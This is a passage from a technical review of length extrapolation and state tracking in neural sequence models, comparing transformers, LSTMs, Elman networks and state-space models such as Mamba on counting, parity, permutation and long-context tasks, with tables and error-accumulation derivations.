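Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, trained one-layer networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three variables. Each network received a noisy record of one variable and learned to predict its next value. The networks were either GPT-style transformers or linear recurrent units, which are state-space layers whose update, like S4's, is the same at every step. The researchers then tested how well they could recover the two missing variables from each layer's output, and whether states close together in the true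 system stayed close together in that output.

The state-space layer was better on every measure before training. Its initial matrix rotates the hidden state at each step, so inputs from different times point in different directions and remain distinguishable. The transformer was much worse at first but gradually approached the same quality. After training, the state-space models predicted slightly better but were more sensitive to noise. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to redundancy in what the models store.

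This is good evidence that the architecture provides a useful starting point, but weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the test trajectories came from the same Lorenz system as the training data and the transformer's disadvantage shrank with training. The study left selective models such as Mamba to future work. *PhyxMamba* (2025) reports that a Mamba network reconstructed chaotic systems better than the alternatives tested in its place, and credits Mamba with a favourable bias for such systems.

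In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found that a single attention layer can act as a delay embedding that adapts to its input, if it has enough context and enough dimensions. They also found that a single attention head, without the rest of the transformer, can't add one past value and subtract another, because attention weights are never negative. Predicting the motion of a frictionless spring requires this subtraction, since the spring's next position is a multiple of its current position minus its previous one. A full transformer can supply the minus sign with its other components.

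Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) tested extrapolation more directly in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*. They trained two-layer transformers on one variable from one system and had them forecast a different system without retraining. Across 100 pairs of systems, the forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average. The transformers used more past values when the new system had more dimensions, as Takens' theorem requires, although the input didn't state the number of dimensions. The error in the long-run distribution of their forecasts fell roughly in proportion to 1/C, where C is the context length. A longer context helped with an unfamiliar system because the model had to learn the system's behaviour from the context itself.

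## Experiments on counting and state tracking at unseen lengths

In counting and state tracking, the inputs fully determine the true state, so researchers can train a network on short sequences and check its answers on longer ones.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models across 15 tasks on sequences of up to 40 tokens, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They reported each architecture's average accuracy in its best run. Elman networks and LSTMs scored 100% on parity, while transformers scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The hidden states of one Elman network fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the latest bit. Recurrence didn't help with repeating a string, where all three architectures scored below 58%. On a sorting task, transformers scored 92% and Elman networks 28%.

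The transformers' scores are the best from five options for encoding position, one of which was no encoding. Delétang and colleagues still suspected that the encodings contributed to the failures on long strings. When transformers had to reverse a string, their first-layer activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. A transformer that fails on long strings may therefore have learned the wrong rule, or a usable rule that breaks down when the position signals are unfamiliar.

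### Counting past fifty

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tried to remove two such obstacles. They numbered positions from a random starting point, so that training covered all the positions needed in the test. They also trained the networks to output every number the test required, because if a network has only ever counted to 50, its failure to output "51" is weak evidence that it cannot count.

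In the main task, the input is a number followed by a row of a's. After "45, a, a, a" the right answer is 48. Training sequences had at most 50 a's, although the total could reach 100, and test sequences had between 51 and 100 a's. Another task was to count a's modulo 10. In selective counting, the input mixed up to ten different letters, and the network had to report how often the current letter had occurred so far. The last task combined selective counting with counting modulo 4.

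The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four-layer networks on sequences longer than those in training, using the best of five runs. RWKV is a newer recurrent model that keeps a discounted average of past inputs.

| Model | Count from a given number | Modulo 10 | Selective | Selective, modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
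| S4 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 38 |
| Mamba | 98 | 17 | 97 | 60 |
| RWKV | 94 | 13 | 100 | 57 |
| Transformer, no positions | 46 | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| Transformer, sine waves | 49 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Transformer, learned position vectors | 52 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 99 | 12 | 53 | 40 |

The LSTM was also perfect with one layer, but transformers often needed more. With rotary positions (queries and keys rotated by position), their accuracy on the main task rose from 38% with one layer to 93% with two and 99% with four.

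Chang and Bisk attribute the weaker results of Mamba and RWKV to their updates, which lack the nonlinearity of older recurrent networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because S4 also lacks this nonlinearity and was perfect on the first two tasks. The proofs about eigenvalues suggest a more specific reason, which is that Mamba and RWKV can't rotate their state to count modulo 10 as S4 can. In the selective task modulo 4, each counter should rotate for only one letter, but S4 applies the same rotation to every letter, and its accuracy dropped to 38%.

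The scores are optimistic, since Chang and Bisk also picked the point in each training run where test accuracy was highest. The results show that training can reach a solution, but not that it usually does. A transformer that stored position in a single number reached 84% on the main task in its best run, but its median was 31%. The rotary transformer was more dependable, with a median of 97%, but it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences.

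### Why the best position encoding varies by task

The rotary transformer scored 12% on counting modulo 10, and it did no better at the lengths it had trained on. This is because, if every token is the letter a, all the value vectors in the first attention layer are the same vector v. The output is a weighted average of copies of v, so it is v whether there are 3 tokens or 30. Rotary encoding changes only the weights, so it makes no difference. The same argument applies to every later layer, and to a transformer with no position encoding. Sinusoidal and learned position encodings are added to each token's vector, which makes the values differ. A special start token also makes them differ, and with one, both of the failing transformers could count modulo 10 at training lengths.

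Position information interferes with selective counting. If k of the n tokens so far match the current letter, attention can compute the fraction k/n from the letters alone. It can also compute 1/n from the first token, and the two together give k. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on distance, and Chang and Bisk suspect that the network has trouble cancelling this effect. In support, they found that attention scores varied with position more under rotary encoding than under any other.

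The ranking changes again when attention has to pick out a token by its position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) finds that, on such a task, the learned rule transfers exactly to new lengths with rotary encoding but is tied to the training range with absolute positions. Accuracy with rotary encoding still falls as length increases, because attention spreads over more tokens. A result about transformers at unseen lengths therefore applies only to transformers with the position encoding tested.

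### Three ways to supervise a running total

Models tested beyond their training length always face unfamiliar positions. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much data each architecture needs to learn a task at the training lengths. Their main task was addition modulo m, with nine values of m from 2 (parity) to 100 and maximum lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30. They also tested the composition of permutations of five objects.

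Take the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with m = 5. The running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three kinds of supervision:

- **Answer only:** the model reads the input and outputs 0.
- **Steps afterwards:** the model reads the whole input and then writes 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. For language models, this is known as chain of thought.
- **Running answer:** the model outputs 2 on reading the 2, then 3 on reading the 1, and so on.

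The transformer had six layers and followed the design of GPT-2, and the LSTM had one layer. The third model was a dense state-space model with the update hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁, which is an affine recurrence without the added constant. Each token has its own full matrix, whereas Mamba's matrices are diagonal.

### The search for the smallest sufficient dataset

For each combination of model, task and supervision, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for N*, the size of the smallest dataset from which the model learns the task. They trained 15 networks at each size, using three learning rates and five seeds. A size passed if at least one of the 15 reached a loss below 0.0001 on new sequences within 250,000 training steps. They started with 16 million sequences, or however many the task allowed, and divided the size by 1,000 until a size failed. They then repeatedly tried the midpoint between the largest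 failure and the smallest success. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

These are the results for parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to 20:

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Steps afterwards | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Running answer | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

With lengths up to 30 and answers only, the LSTM needed 54 examples and the dense model 70, while the transformer did not pass at any size. With lengths up to 10, the LSTM needed 21 examples. The transformer did pass at these lengths, but needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 strings of those lengths.

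The transformer did best when it wrote out its steps after reading the input, because it could then look up the previous total. When it has to give a running answer, its fixed stack of layers must compute each total from the inputs in one pass, perhaps by a parallel shortcut. For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 20, the transformer needed 1,700 examples when it wrote the steps afterwards and 2 million when it gave a running answer. The LSTM needed 80 with a running answer. Recurrent models have trouble writing the steps afterwards for the same reason they have trouble copying.

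When a model is trained on the running answer at each step, longer sequences should make learning easier because they contain more labelled steps. This was true of the LSTM, which needed 153 examples for the modulo 5 task when the maximum length was 5, but only 47 when it was 30. For the transformer, the same increase in length raised the number of examples needed for parity from 27 to 11,700.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran a version close to the engineer's 30 strings. They filled the training set with the shortest strings first but still required the model to be accurate up to the maximum length. With answers only and a maximum of 30 bits, the LSTM learned parity from 16 strings, which must all have had four bits or fewer. So an LSTM can learn "parity of all the bits" from data that fit "parity of the first four bits" equally well. The transformer needed strings of nearly the full length.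 With steps afterwards and a maximum of 20 bits, it needed about a million examples, roughly the number of strings of 19 bits or fewer.

The engineer still couldn't count on getting the right rule. The figure of 16 requires only one success in 15 runs, and Ebrahimi and colleagues could recognise that success because they had longer strings to check it on.

The values of N* are also noisy. With steps afterwards and lengths up to 10, the LSTM needed 544,400 examples modulo 10 but 67,000 modulo 15, which ought to be harder. "Not learned" can be misleading too, because the loss threshold is strict. With answers only, the LSTM never reached the threshold for addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 30, yet the LSTM Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on the largest dataset for that task scored 100% at length 60. Twofold or threefold differences between models therefore mean little, but most gaps between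 the transformer and the recurrent models are far larger.

### The sharing factor

A network that has learned one reusable update can apply what it learns at one length to all the others. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues define the sharing factor

κ = (N₂* + N₃* + … + N_L*) / N*_joint

where Nₙ* is the smallest sufficient dataset for a model that handles only sequences of length n, and N*_joint is the smallest for a single model that handles all lengths from 2 to L.

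Suppose that separate models need 20 examples for length 2, 30 for length 3 and 50 for length 4, or 100 in total. If one model can learn all three lengths from 25 examples, κ is 4, and learning one length helps it learn the others. If it needs 100, κ is 1, and learning them together saves no data. If it needs 400, κ is 0.25, and training separate models would take a quarter of the data.

For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's sharing factor was close to 1 or below it with all three kinds of supervision (answers only, running answers, and steps afterwards). It was lowest with steps afterwards, at 0.28, although the transformer otherwise learned most efficiently in that format. One transformer for all lengths therefore needed about 3.6 times as much data in that format as nine separate ones combined. The LSTM and the dense model had factors far above 1 with answers only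 and with running answers, but about 1 with steps afterwards. Mamba's factor was slightly higher than the transformer's in the first two formats and also fell well below 1 with steps afterwards. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret a factor below 1 as destructive interference, in which separate solutions for each length compete for the network's capacity. The 0.28 may have a simpler explanation. If every input has ten numbers, the fifth total always appears at position 15 and always depends on the number at position 5, so a transformer can learn a fixed link between the two positions. That link fails when the length varies, because position 15 holds the sixth total for an input of nine numbers. On this explanation, a single length is unusually easy to learn, so the sharing factor would be low even if nothing competed for capacity. The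 transformer needed 30 examples for length 10 alone, against 1,100 for all lengths up to 10.

### Whether sharing goes with extrapolation

The sharing factor would be very useful if it predicted length extrapolation, because a developer could compute it without any long sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the two go together. They tested models at twice the maximum training length, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. These are the scores for addition modulo 5 after training on lengths up to 10:

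| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Steps afterwards | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Running answer | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four high scores belong to the four combinations with high sharing factors. In the middle row, which is the most informative, the recurrent models fail as badly as the transformer. The same LSTM extrapolates perfectly when it writes its steps during the input, but not at all when it has to write them afterward. A recurrent architecture is therefore not enough for length extrapolation. The sharing factor reflects this, unlike a simple division into recurrent and non-recurrent models.

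This is only a correlation over nine combinations, which split into two clear groups. Any other property that separates the same groups, such as whether the model can solve the task without storing the whole input, would fit equally well. Mamba's factors lie in between, so it would have been a better test, but the published results at double length don't include it.

The parity results also include an apparent exception. With answers only, the LSTM needed 14 examples to learn length 5 alone, 101 for length 10, 252 for length 20 and 309 for length 30. That is 676 examples in total, while a single model learned every length up to 30 from 54, so the sharing factor is at least 12. Yet the LSTM scored only 0.02 at length 60, although it scored 1.00 at length 40 after training on lengths up to 20. The comparison isn't exact, because Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the models for the length test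 on the largest available dataset instead of the smallest sufficient one. But it suggests that a network can share one update across 30 steps and still fail later, perhaps because small errors in its hidden state build up.

### Separating attention from positions

The way GPT-2 represents position could also explain the transformer's near-zero scores. The model learns a separate vector for each position, and the vector for any position that training sequences never reach keeps its random initial value. Even a transformer that had learned a reusable rule could therefore fail at double length.

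Ebrahimi and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the sharing factor in two more transformers, modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which use rotary positions. Both were the same size as the original and showed similarly low sharing on both tasks. Mamba, which has no position vectors, also had a low factor with steps afterwards. So GPT-2's learned positions are not the only cause of poor sharing. But the published results don't include tests of the Llama and Pythia variants on longer sequences, so they don't show how much of the failure at double length comes from attention and how much from the positions.

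Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran a broader search in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, covering nine position encodings and three model sizes. They trained on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 256. As in the counting experiments, no encoding was best on every task. Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its position, and relative encodings worked for finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and returning what followed it. For tracking how deeply brackets were nested, only one run succeeded, using a transformer with a start token and no position encoding.

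None of the 27 combinations extrapolated on parity, but the transformers had trouble learning parity at all, so this is weaker evidence than it seems about whether their position encodings would let a learned rule extrapolate. In a separate experiment on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256, accuracy on the training examples was between 50% and 59%. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimisation. However, their training lasted 2,048 steps, while Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed up to 250,000 and got a transformer to learn parity at length 10.

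*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison, because its models did learn the task. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the model has to predict who ends up with which ball. Training sequences had 2 to 10 swaps. One model was a transformer that applied the same block of weights once for each swap. The paper compared it with an ordinary seven-layer transformer because the two used about the same amount of computation in training.

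Position encoding greatly affected the repeated-block model. Without it, the model got all five balls right in 90.6% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps, compared with 18.0% with absolute sine-wave positions, although both versions were perfect at the training lengths. When the sine-wave positions repeated every two swaps, so that longer sequences contained no new ones, accuracy was 87.1%, so position information was not harmful in itself.

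Without position encodings, the ordinary transformer still reached only 28.1% on 11 to 19 swaps and 0% on 20 to 40. A larger one with 12 layers reached 38.1% and 0%. A parallel shortcut with seven layers could cover 128 swaps, so depth doesn't rule out a solution at these lengths, but training didn't find one that extrapolated. A larger repeated-block model, with four layers in its block, got 35.1% of the sequences with 20 to 40 swaps entirely right. Position encodings and architecture therefore both matter on this task, and comparing a recurrent network with a transformer that uses absolute position encodings will overstate how much of the gap is due to attention.

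Repeating a block also has limits. Each swap has to arrive as a single token. When Jung and colleagues spelled out each swap as a short sentence, the repeated-block model couldn't learn the task without position information. With absolute positions it learned the task, but got only 0.3% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps right. On 40 to 80 swaps, every model's accuracy was close to chance. Running the block more than once per swap helped a little. In one model, 25% more repetitions raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the repetitions raised it only to 24.4%, and no amount of repetition helped beyond 40 swaps.

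## Predicting the length at which a recurrent model fails

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained an LSTM that learned parity for every length up to 30 but could hardly compute it at length 60. This is an old problem. Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada note in *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks* that trained recurrent networks usually behave like finite-state machines only up to a certain length, a failure researchers call instability. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must arrange its hidden states like the states of the machine, and described the attractors involved (regions that nearby hidden states move towards). Chung and colleagues ask which of today's recurrent models can correct their errors in this way, and at what length the others fail.

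### Why an affine update cannot remove an error

Their theorem is about token sequences that leave every true state unchanged. For parity, 1, 1 is such a sequence, and for permutations of three objects, so is (12), (12). Suppose a network represents each true state g by one vector c_g. Several affine updates in a row amount to a single affine update, so reading the whole sequence changes the hidden state by

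F(h) = A h + b

for some matrix A and vector b. If the network tracks the state exactly, the sequence returns every state's vector to itself, so F(c_g) = c_g for every g. Subtracting this equation for one state from the same equation for another cancels b:

A(c_g − c_g′) = F(c_g) − F(c_g′) = c_g − c_g′

The matrix therefore leaves the difference between any two states' vectors unchanged, along with every combination of such differences. These are the directions in which the network can mistake one state for another. If noise adds an error e in one of these directions, then

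F(c_g + e) = F(c_g) + A e = c_g + e

and the error comes back at full size. For the sign-flipping number that computes parity, the only affine map that returns both 1 and −1 to themselves is the one that changes nothing, so it leaves any error in place too.

The matrix can still shrink errors in directions that don't separate the states. The theorem extends to networks that represent one true state with several vectors, as long as the sequence preserves the distribution of those vectors and different states have different average vectors.

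### Why a state-dependent update can

A state-dependent update must also return every state's vector to itself, but it can shrink the errors around each one. When the hidden state is a single number, a map that leaves two points in place has an average slope of 1 between them. An affine map has the same slope everywhere, so its slope is 1 at both points and errors there don't shrink. A nonlinear map can be nearly flat at the two points and steep in between. The one-entry Elman network with W = 2 has a slope of about 0.17 at its two resting points, so small errors shrink there. Its slope at zero is 2, and an error large enough to cross zero moves the state to the wrong resting point.

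Training doesn't always find weights that correct errors well. To encourage it to, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise inside the tanh of small Elman networks, which pushed the active units towards the flat ends of the curve. The networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols and were still perfectly accurate on strings of a million. Their hidden state returned to its usual position within a few steps of being disturbed. Although LSTMs are state-dependent too, a standard LSTM trained without the noise began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on one language and much earlier on another.

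The correction can also be a separate component. In *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018) passed the hidden state through a second network after every token. They trained this network to recover earlier hidden states from noisy copies. They trained on the parity of 256 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings and tested on the rest. Adding the second network improved accuracy much more than replacing the tanh units with GRUs did. The same architecture did worse without the denoising objective. They didn't test parity on longer strings, so the results are evidence of generalization only to new strings of the same length.

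Networks with state-dependent updates are harder to train quickly. A series of affine updates combines into one affine update, a property that the theorem relies on and that also lets chips process many tokens in parallel. *ParaRNN* (2025) trains state-dependent networks in parallel with Newton's method, which replaces the update with a linear approximation, solves for the whole sequence at once and repeats until the solution stops changing.

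### From drift to a failure length

A trained affine model only approximates an exact one, so it makes a small new error ηⱼ at each step, where a step means one pass through a sequence that leaves the true state unchanged. In the directions that separate the states, the errors add up:

e(t) = e(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁

Whether the total matters depends on how far apart the states are. Chung and colleagues therefore define the distinguishability ratio

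q(t) = R(t) / M(t)

R(t) is the average distance between a hidden state and the centre of all hidden states with the same true state at step t. M(t) is the smallest distance between the centres of two true states. Both distances are measured after multiplying the hidden states by the output layer's weights. As long as q is below 1/2, a hidden state at the average distance is closer to its own centre than to any other.

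If the errors have a constant average drift and M stays fixed, q crosses a threshold τ after about

T ≈ τM / (drift per step)

steps. With a margin M of 2, a threshold of 0.5 and a drift of 0.005 a step, T is 0.5 × 2 / 0.005 = 200. Halving the drift doubles the time. The estimate depends heavily on the errors pointing the same way. If errors of the same size were random and averaged to zero, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and would take about 40,000 steps to reach the same size.

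Storing the hidden state in a low-precision format to save memory causes the same kind of accumulation. According to *ReplaySSM* (2026), later steps of an affine recurrence shrink each rounding error but never remove it, so the parts of the state that decay most slowly accumulate the most error. One remedy is to carry a high-precision state forward and use the rounded copy only to compute outputs.

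### Thirteen architectures trained to length 60

Chung and colleagues trained 13 architectures on parity, addition modulo 6 and the permutation group S₃, with each model giving a running answer at every step. Training began with sequences of length 2 and moved to longer ones, up to 60, whenever accuracy stayed at 95% or above. They then tested each model at lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and recorded the longest at which accuracy was still at least 90%.

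Eleven of the architectures are affine. Negative Mamba is Mamba with factors that can be negative. AUSSM and its simplified version rotate the hidden state without shrinking it. Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Gated DeltaNet-2 and Gated DeltaProduct are delta-rule models that add a forgetting factor to DeltaNet's matrices. The linear network is an Elman network without the tanh. The token-gated network is a linear network with a gate that depends only on the current token. The state-gated network's gate also depends on the hidden state.

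In the table, "1L" and "2L" stand for one and two layers. A dash means the model never completed training up to length 60, and 60 means it completed that training but failed at length 100.

| Model | Parity 1L | Parity 2L | Modulo 6 1L | Modulo 6 2L | S₃ 1L | S₃ 2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – | 60 | – | 60 | – | – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 100 | – | 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 | – | 200 | 100 | – | – |
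| Simple AUSSM | 300 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Linear network | – | 100 | – | 60 | – | – |
| Token-gated network | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (same results) | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 100 | – | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Elman and state-gated networks (same results) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

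The two state-dependent networks reached 1,000 in every column. They also reached 1,000 on two more groups, with eight and twelve elements, where the best of three affine models reached 300 and 500 respectively. A transformer with rotary positions failed at length 100 on parity and addition modulo 6 and didn't complete training on S₃. The theorem doesn't explain the transformer's failures, because a transformer has no recurrent hidden state in which errors could build up.

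Among the affine models, the ability to represent a task is a poor guide to the length at which they fail. AUSSM can count modulo 6 at every length with one layer, while Negative Mamba can't because it can't rotate its state. Yet AUSSM reached only length 200, the same as Negative Mamba.

Each score is the best of 81 runs, so the scores are more favourable than the usual phrase "best of three seeds" suggests. Chung and colleagues ran three seeds at each of 27 training settings and kept the run that extrapolated furthest. Their appendix gives averages over the three seeds at the best setting. The Elman and state-gated networks reached 1,000 with every seed. The token-gated network's best run on S₃ reached 1,000, but its average was 467 with a standard deviation of 462, which means that the other two seeds reached only 200. AUSSM's best run on parity also reached 1,000, but its average was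 533 ± 451. The appendix omits the delta-rule models. For one-layer Simple AUSSM on parity, it gives an average of 500, while the main table gives a best run of 300, so the two figures can't both be right.

Results also differ between papers. Shakerinava and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, and their one-layer AUSSM reached 940 on addition modulo 6. Their Elman networks failed on addition modulo 60 and on the even permutations of five objects, so a state-dependent network doesn't always learn the task. The all-or-nothing 90% threshold can also hide differences between models. KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 have identical rows in the table, but *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports that when both were trained at length 128 and tested at 512, Gated DeltaNet-2 was 21.8 percentage points more accurate on S₃.

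### Separating error correction from representation

The Elman network and the linear network differ only in the tanh, but they are not a controlled comparison because removing the tanh also changes what the network can represent. The linear network multiplies its state by the same matrix for every token, so the updates for a swap and the identity can differ only by a constant vector d. If each true state is represented by one fixed vector, the identity leaves that vector unchanged, so a swap adds d and two swaps add 2d. Two swaps must also restore the original vector, so d is zero and the network can't distinguish a swap from the identity.

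A similar argument applies to the one-layer token-gated network. Its gates only multiply entries by positive numbers, so a swap can't reverse any direction that the identity token leaves unchanged. Its long runs must therefore rely on something other than fixed vectors.

Affine models that can represent the task give the theorem better support. One layer of AUSSM can represent addition modulo 6, and one layer of Gated DeltaProduct can represent S₃ if its forgetting factor stays close enough to 1. Both learned the task at the training lengths, but even their best runs stayed above 90% accuracy only up to lengths of 200 and 400, respectively.

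Chung and colleagues also replaced the Elman network's tanh with other functions and retrained it on S₃. It still reached length 1,000 with four of them, including one that sets negative entries to zero and one that sorts the entries in pairs. It failed with two functions that rescale the whole vector at once. The researchers suggest, as an intuition and not a proof, that rescaling treats nearly all directions alike and so can't single out the ones that separate the states. But these two versions never completed training, so the result doesn't show that they failed because errors built up over long sequences.

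### What happens to an injected error

In a more direct test, Chung and colleagues added a little random noise to the hidden state at step 20 of an S₃ sequence and compared the run with an undisturbed one on the same tokens. The difference between the runs fell to about five millionths of its original size in the Elman network and about 40 millionths in the state-gated network, but only to 44% in Gated DeltaProduct.

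In Mamba, the difference between a clean and a disturbed hidden state had shrunk to 26% of its initial size by step 60. An affine update multiplies this difference by the same factors as the difference between two true states, so the information shrinks along with the error and nothing is corrected. In the token-gated network, the error had grown about 400 billion times by step 500, but the distances between true states had grown too, and the model was still at least 90% accurate at that length. A fading disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, and a model can still be accurate when the disturbance grows. The distinguishability ratio accounts for both cases because it compares the error with the distance between true states.

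On longer S₃ sequences, the ratio stayed below 0.5 in both state-dependent networks. In Mamba and Mamba-3, which had not learned the task with one layer, it was above 0.5 from the start. In Negative Mamba, the token-gated network and Gated DeltaProduct, it started below 0.5 and rose above 0.5 before the model failed. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, most of the spread was initially in directions that don't separate the states, but by the time they failed, most of it was in directions that do.

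### Why parity is a weak test

Seven of the eleven affine architectures reached 1,000 on parity, but only one did so on another task. An uncorrected error does little harm on parity because the error in the sign-flipping number changes sign with the state and never grows, and the output layer only has to check whether the number is positive. Chung and colleagues measured this directly in Negative Mamba and the token-gated network. On parity, errors stayed about the same size after sequences that preserve the true state, so neither model was correcting them.

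With more states, a smaller error is enough to produce a wrong answer. Suppose the k states of addition modulo k are equally spaced around a circle, and each token turns the hidden state 0.1° too far. With two states, the answer goes wrong once the total error passes 90°, after 900 tokens. With six states the limit is 30°, reached after 300 tokens, and with 60 states it is 3°, reached after 30.

This crowding isn't special to circles. Chung and colleagues proved that if the centres of n states lie within a distance B of their average and span r dimensions, then

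M ≤ 2B / (n^(1/r) − 1)

In two dimensions, the smallest separation is at most about 1.4B for six states and 0.3B for 60. This limit is higher in more dimensions, so a model doesn't always fail earlier on a larger group.

### Inputs that repair the hidden state

Groups are a hard case for affine models because no group element erases the effect of earlier inputs, whereas many real inputs do. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on Python sessions that repeatedly rearrange five variables and sometimes print the value of one. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues was trained on sessions of up to 64 commands, with a printout at least every eight. It tracked the variables with all five seeds when sessions had 128 commands and a printout every 16.

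This is a better record than most affine models have on S₃, even though S₅ is a harder group. The printouts may be part of the reason. An affine update can multiply the old state by zero and add the newly revealed one, which removes any error in the old state. This is consistent with the no-correction theorem, which covers only sequences that preserve every state. Siems and colleagues did not test whether their model uses printouts this way.

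They also describe a different problem for affine models. Suppose a command swaps two variables with probability 1/2, and a later printout rules out some of the possible arrangements. The remaining probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1. The size of that correction depends on the current state, so an affine update can't make it and the output layer has to. In one of their examples, the numbers in the hidden state halve with every cycle, so after 30 cycles they are less than a billionth of their original size. A model could prevent this by rescaling the whole vector, but that kind of operation failed on S₃, so the form of correction a model needs depends on the task.

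### How far the ratio forecasts a failure

To test the predicted crossing time, Chung and colleagues ran each S₃ model on 200 sequences of 1,500 tokens. At every step, they used the correct answers to sort the hidden states by true state and computed q. They defined the crossing time as the first step after the training length from which q, calculated from 50-step averages of R and M, stayed at or above 0.5 for 50 steps. Across 107 runs, the logarithm of the crossing time had a correlation of 0.87 with the logarithm of the longest length passed, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation.

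The median ratio at the longest length passed was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.08. So the trained models tolerated about twice the spread that the threshold of 0.5 allows. One likely reason is that an error produces a wrong answer only if it points towards another state, and many errors don't.

This supports the explanation more than it supports using the ratio as a forecast. To find out whether q has crossed 0.5 by step 400, a developer has to run the model for 400 steps and know the correct answers, and could then check the model's answers directly. The correlation is just as high with a threshold of 2 or 4 (0.88 and 0.89). A typical model has already failed by the time its ratio gets that high, so the correlation can be strong even when the ratio gives no advance warning.

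The formula for T would give a true forecast if one could measure the drift on short sequences, but Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the drift can't be recovered from a trained model. It depends partly on how errors enter from directions that the theorem doesn't constrain. Measuring the sharing factor requires no sequences longer than those in training, but there is less evidence that it predicts extrapolation.

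The ratio could still give some warning. If q starts near zero, grows steadily and reaches 0.5 at step 200, it will reach 1 at about step 400, so a developer could estimate the failure length from a run half as long. Chung and colleagues did not test such forecasts, which would require knowing the true state at every step. This is easy for a group of six permutations but not for ordinary text.

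## Evidence from large pretrained language models

Nobody can list the true states of ordinary text, so researchers instead measure how well a pretrained language model predicts text beyond its training length, or give it a task with a known answer, such as finding a number hidden in a long document.

### Beyond the training length

Jerry Huang (2025), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, compared three models with 2.7 billion weights each, trained on the same data: Mamba-2, a transformer, and a hybrid with both kinds of layer. Huang also included three baselines of similar size but different training: RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrence with attention over a limited window of recent tokens; RWKV, which is recurrent; and Sheared-LLaMA, which is a transformer. The table gives the accuracy of all six on RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding and using information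 in a long input. Huang lists the training length as about 4,000 tokens (4K) for RWKV and Sheared-LLaMA and 2K for the rest.

| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid | 39.1 | 30.4 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Transformer | 46.6 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RecurrentGemma | 78.8 | 71.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| RWKV | 68.1 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 |
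| Sheared-LLaMA | 84.4 | 69.9 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every model got worse beyond its training length. Both transformers' accuracy fell to almost zero as soon as the length doubled, while the recurrent and hybrid models kept between a third and two thirds of theirs. Both transformers use rotary positions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the position encoding.

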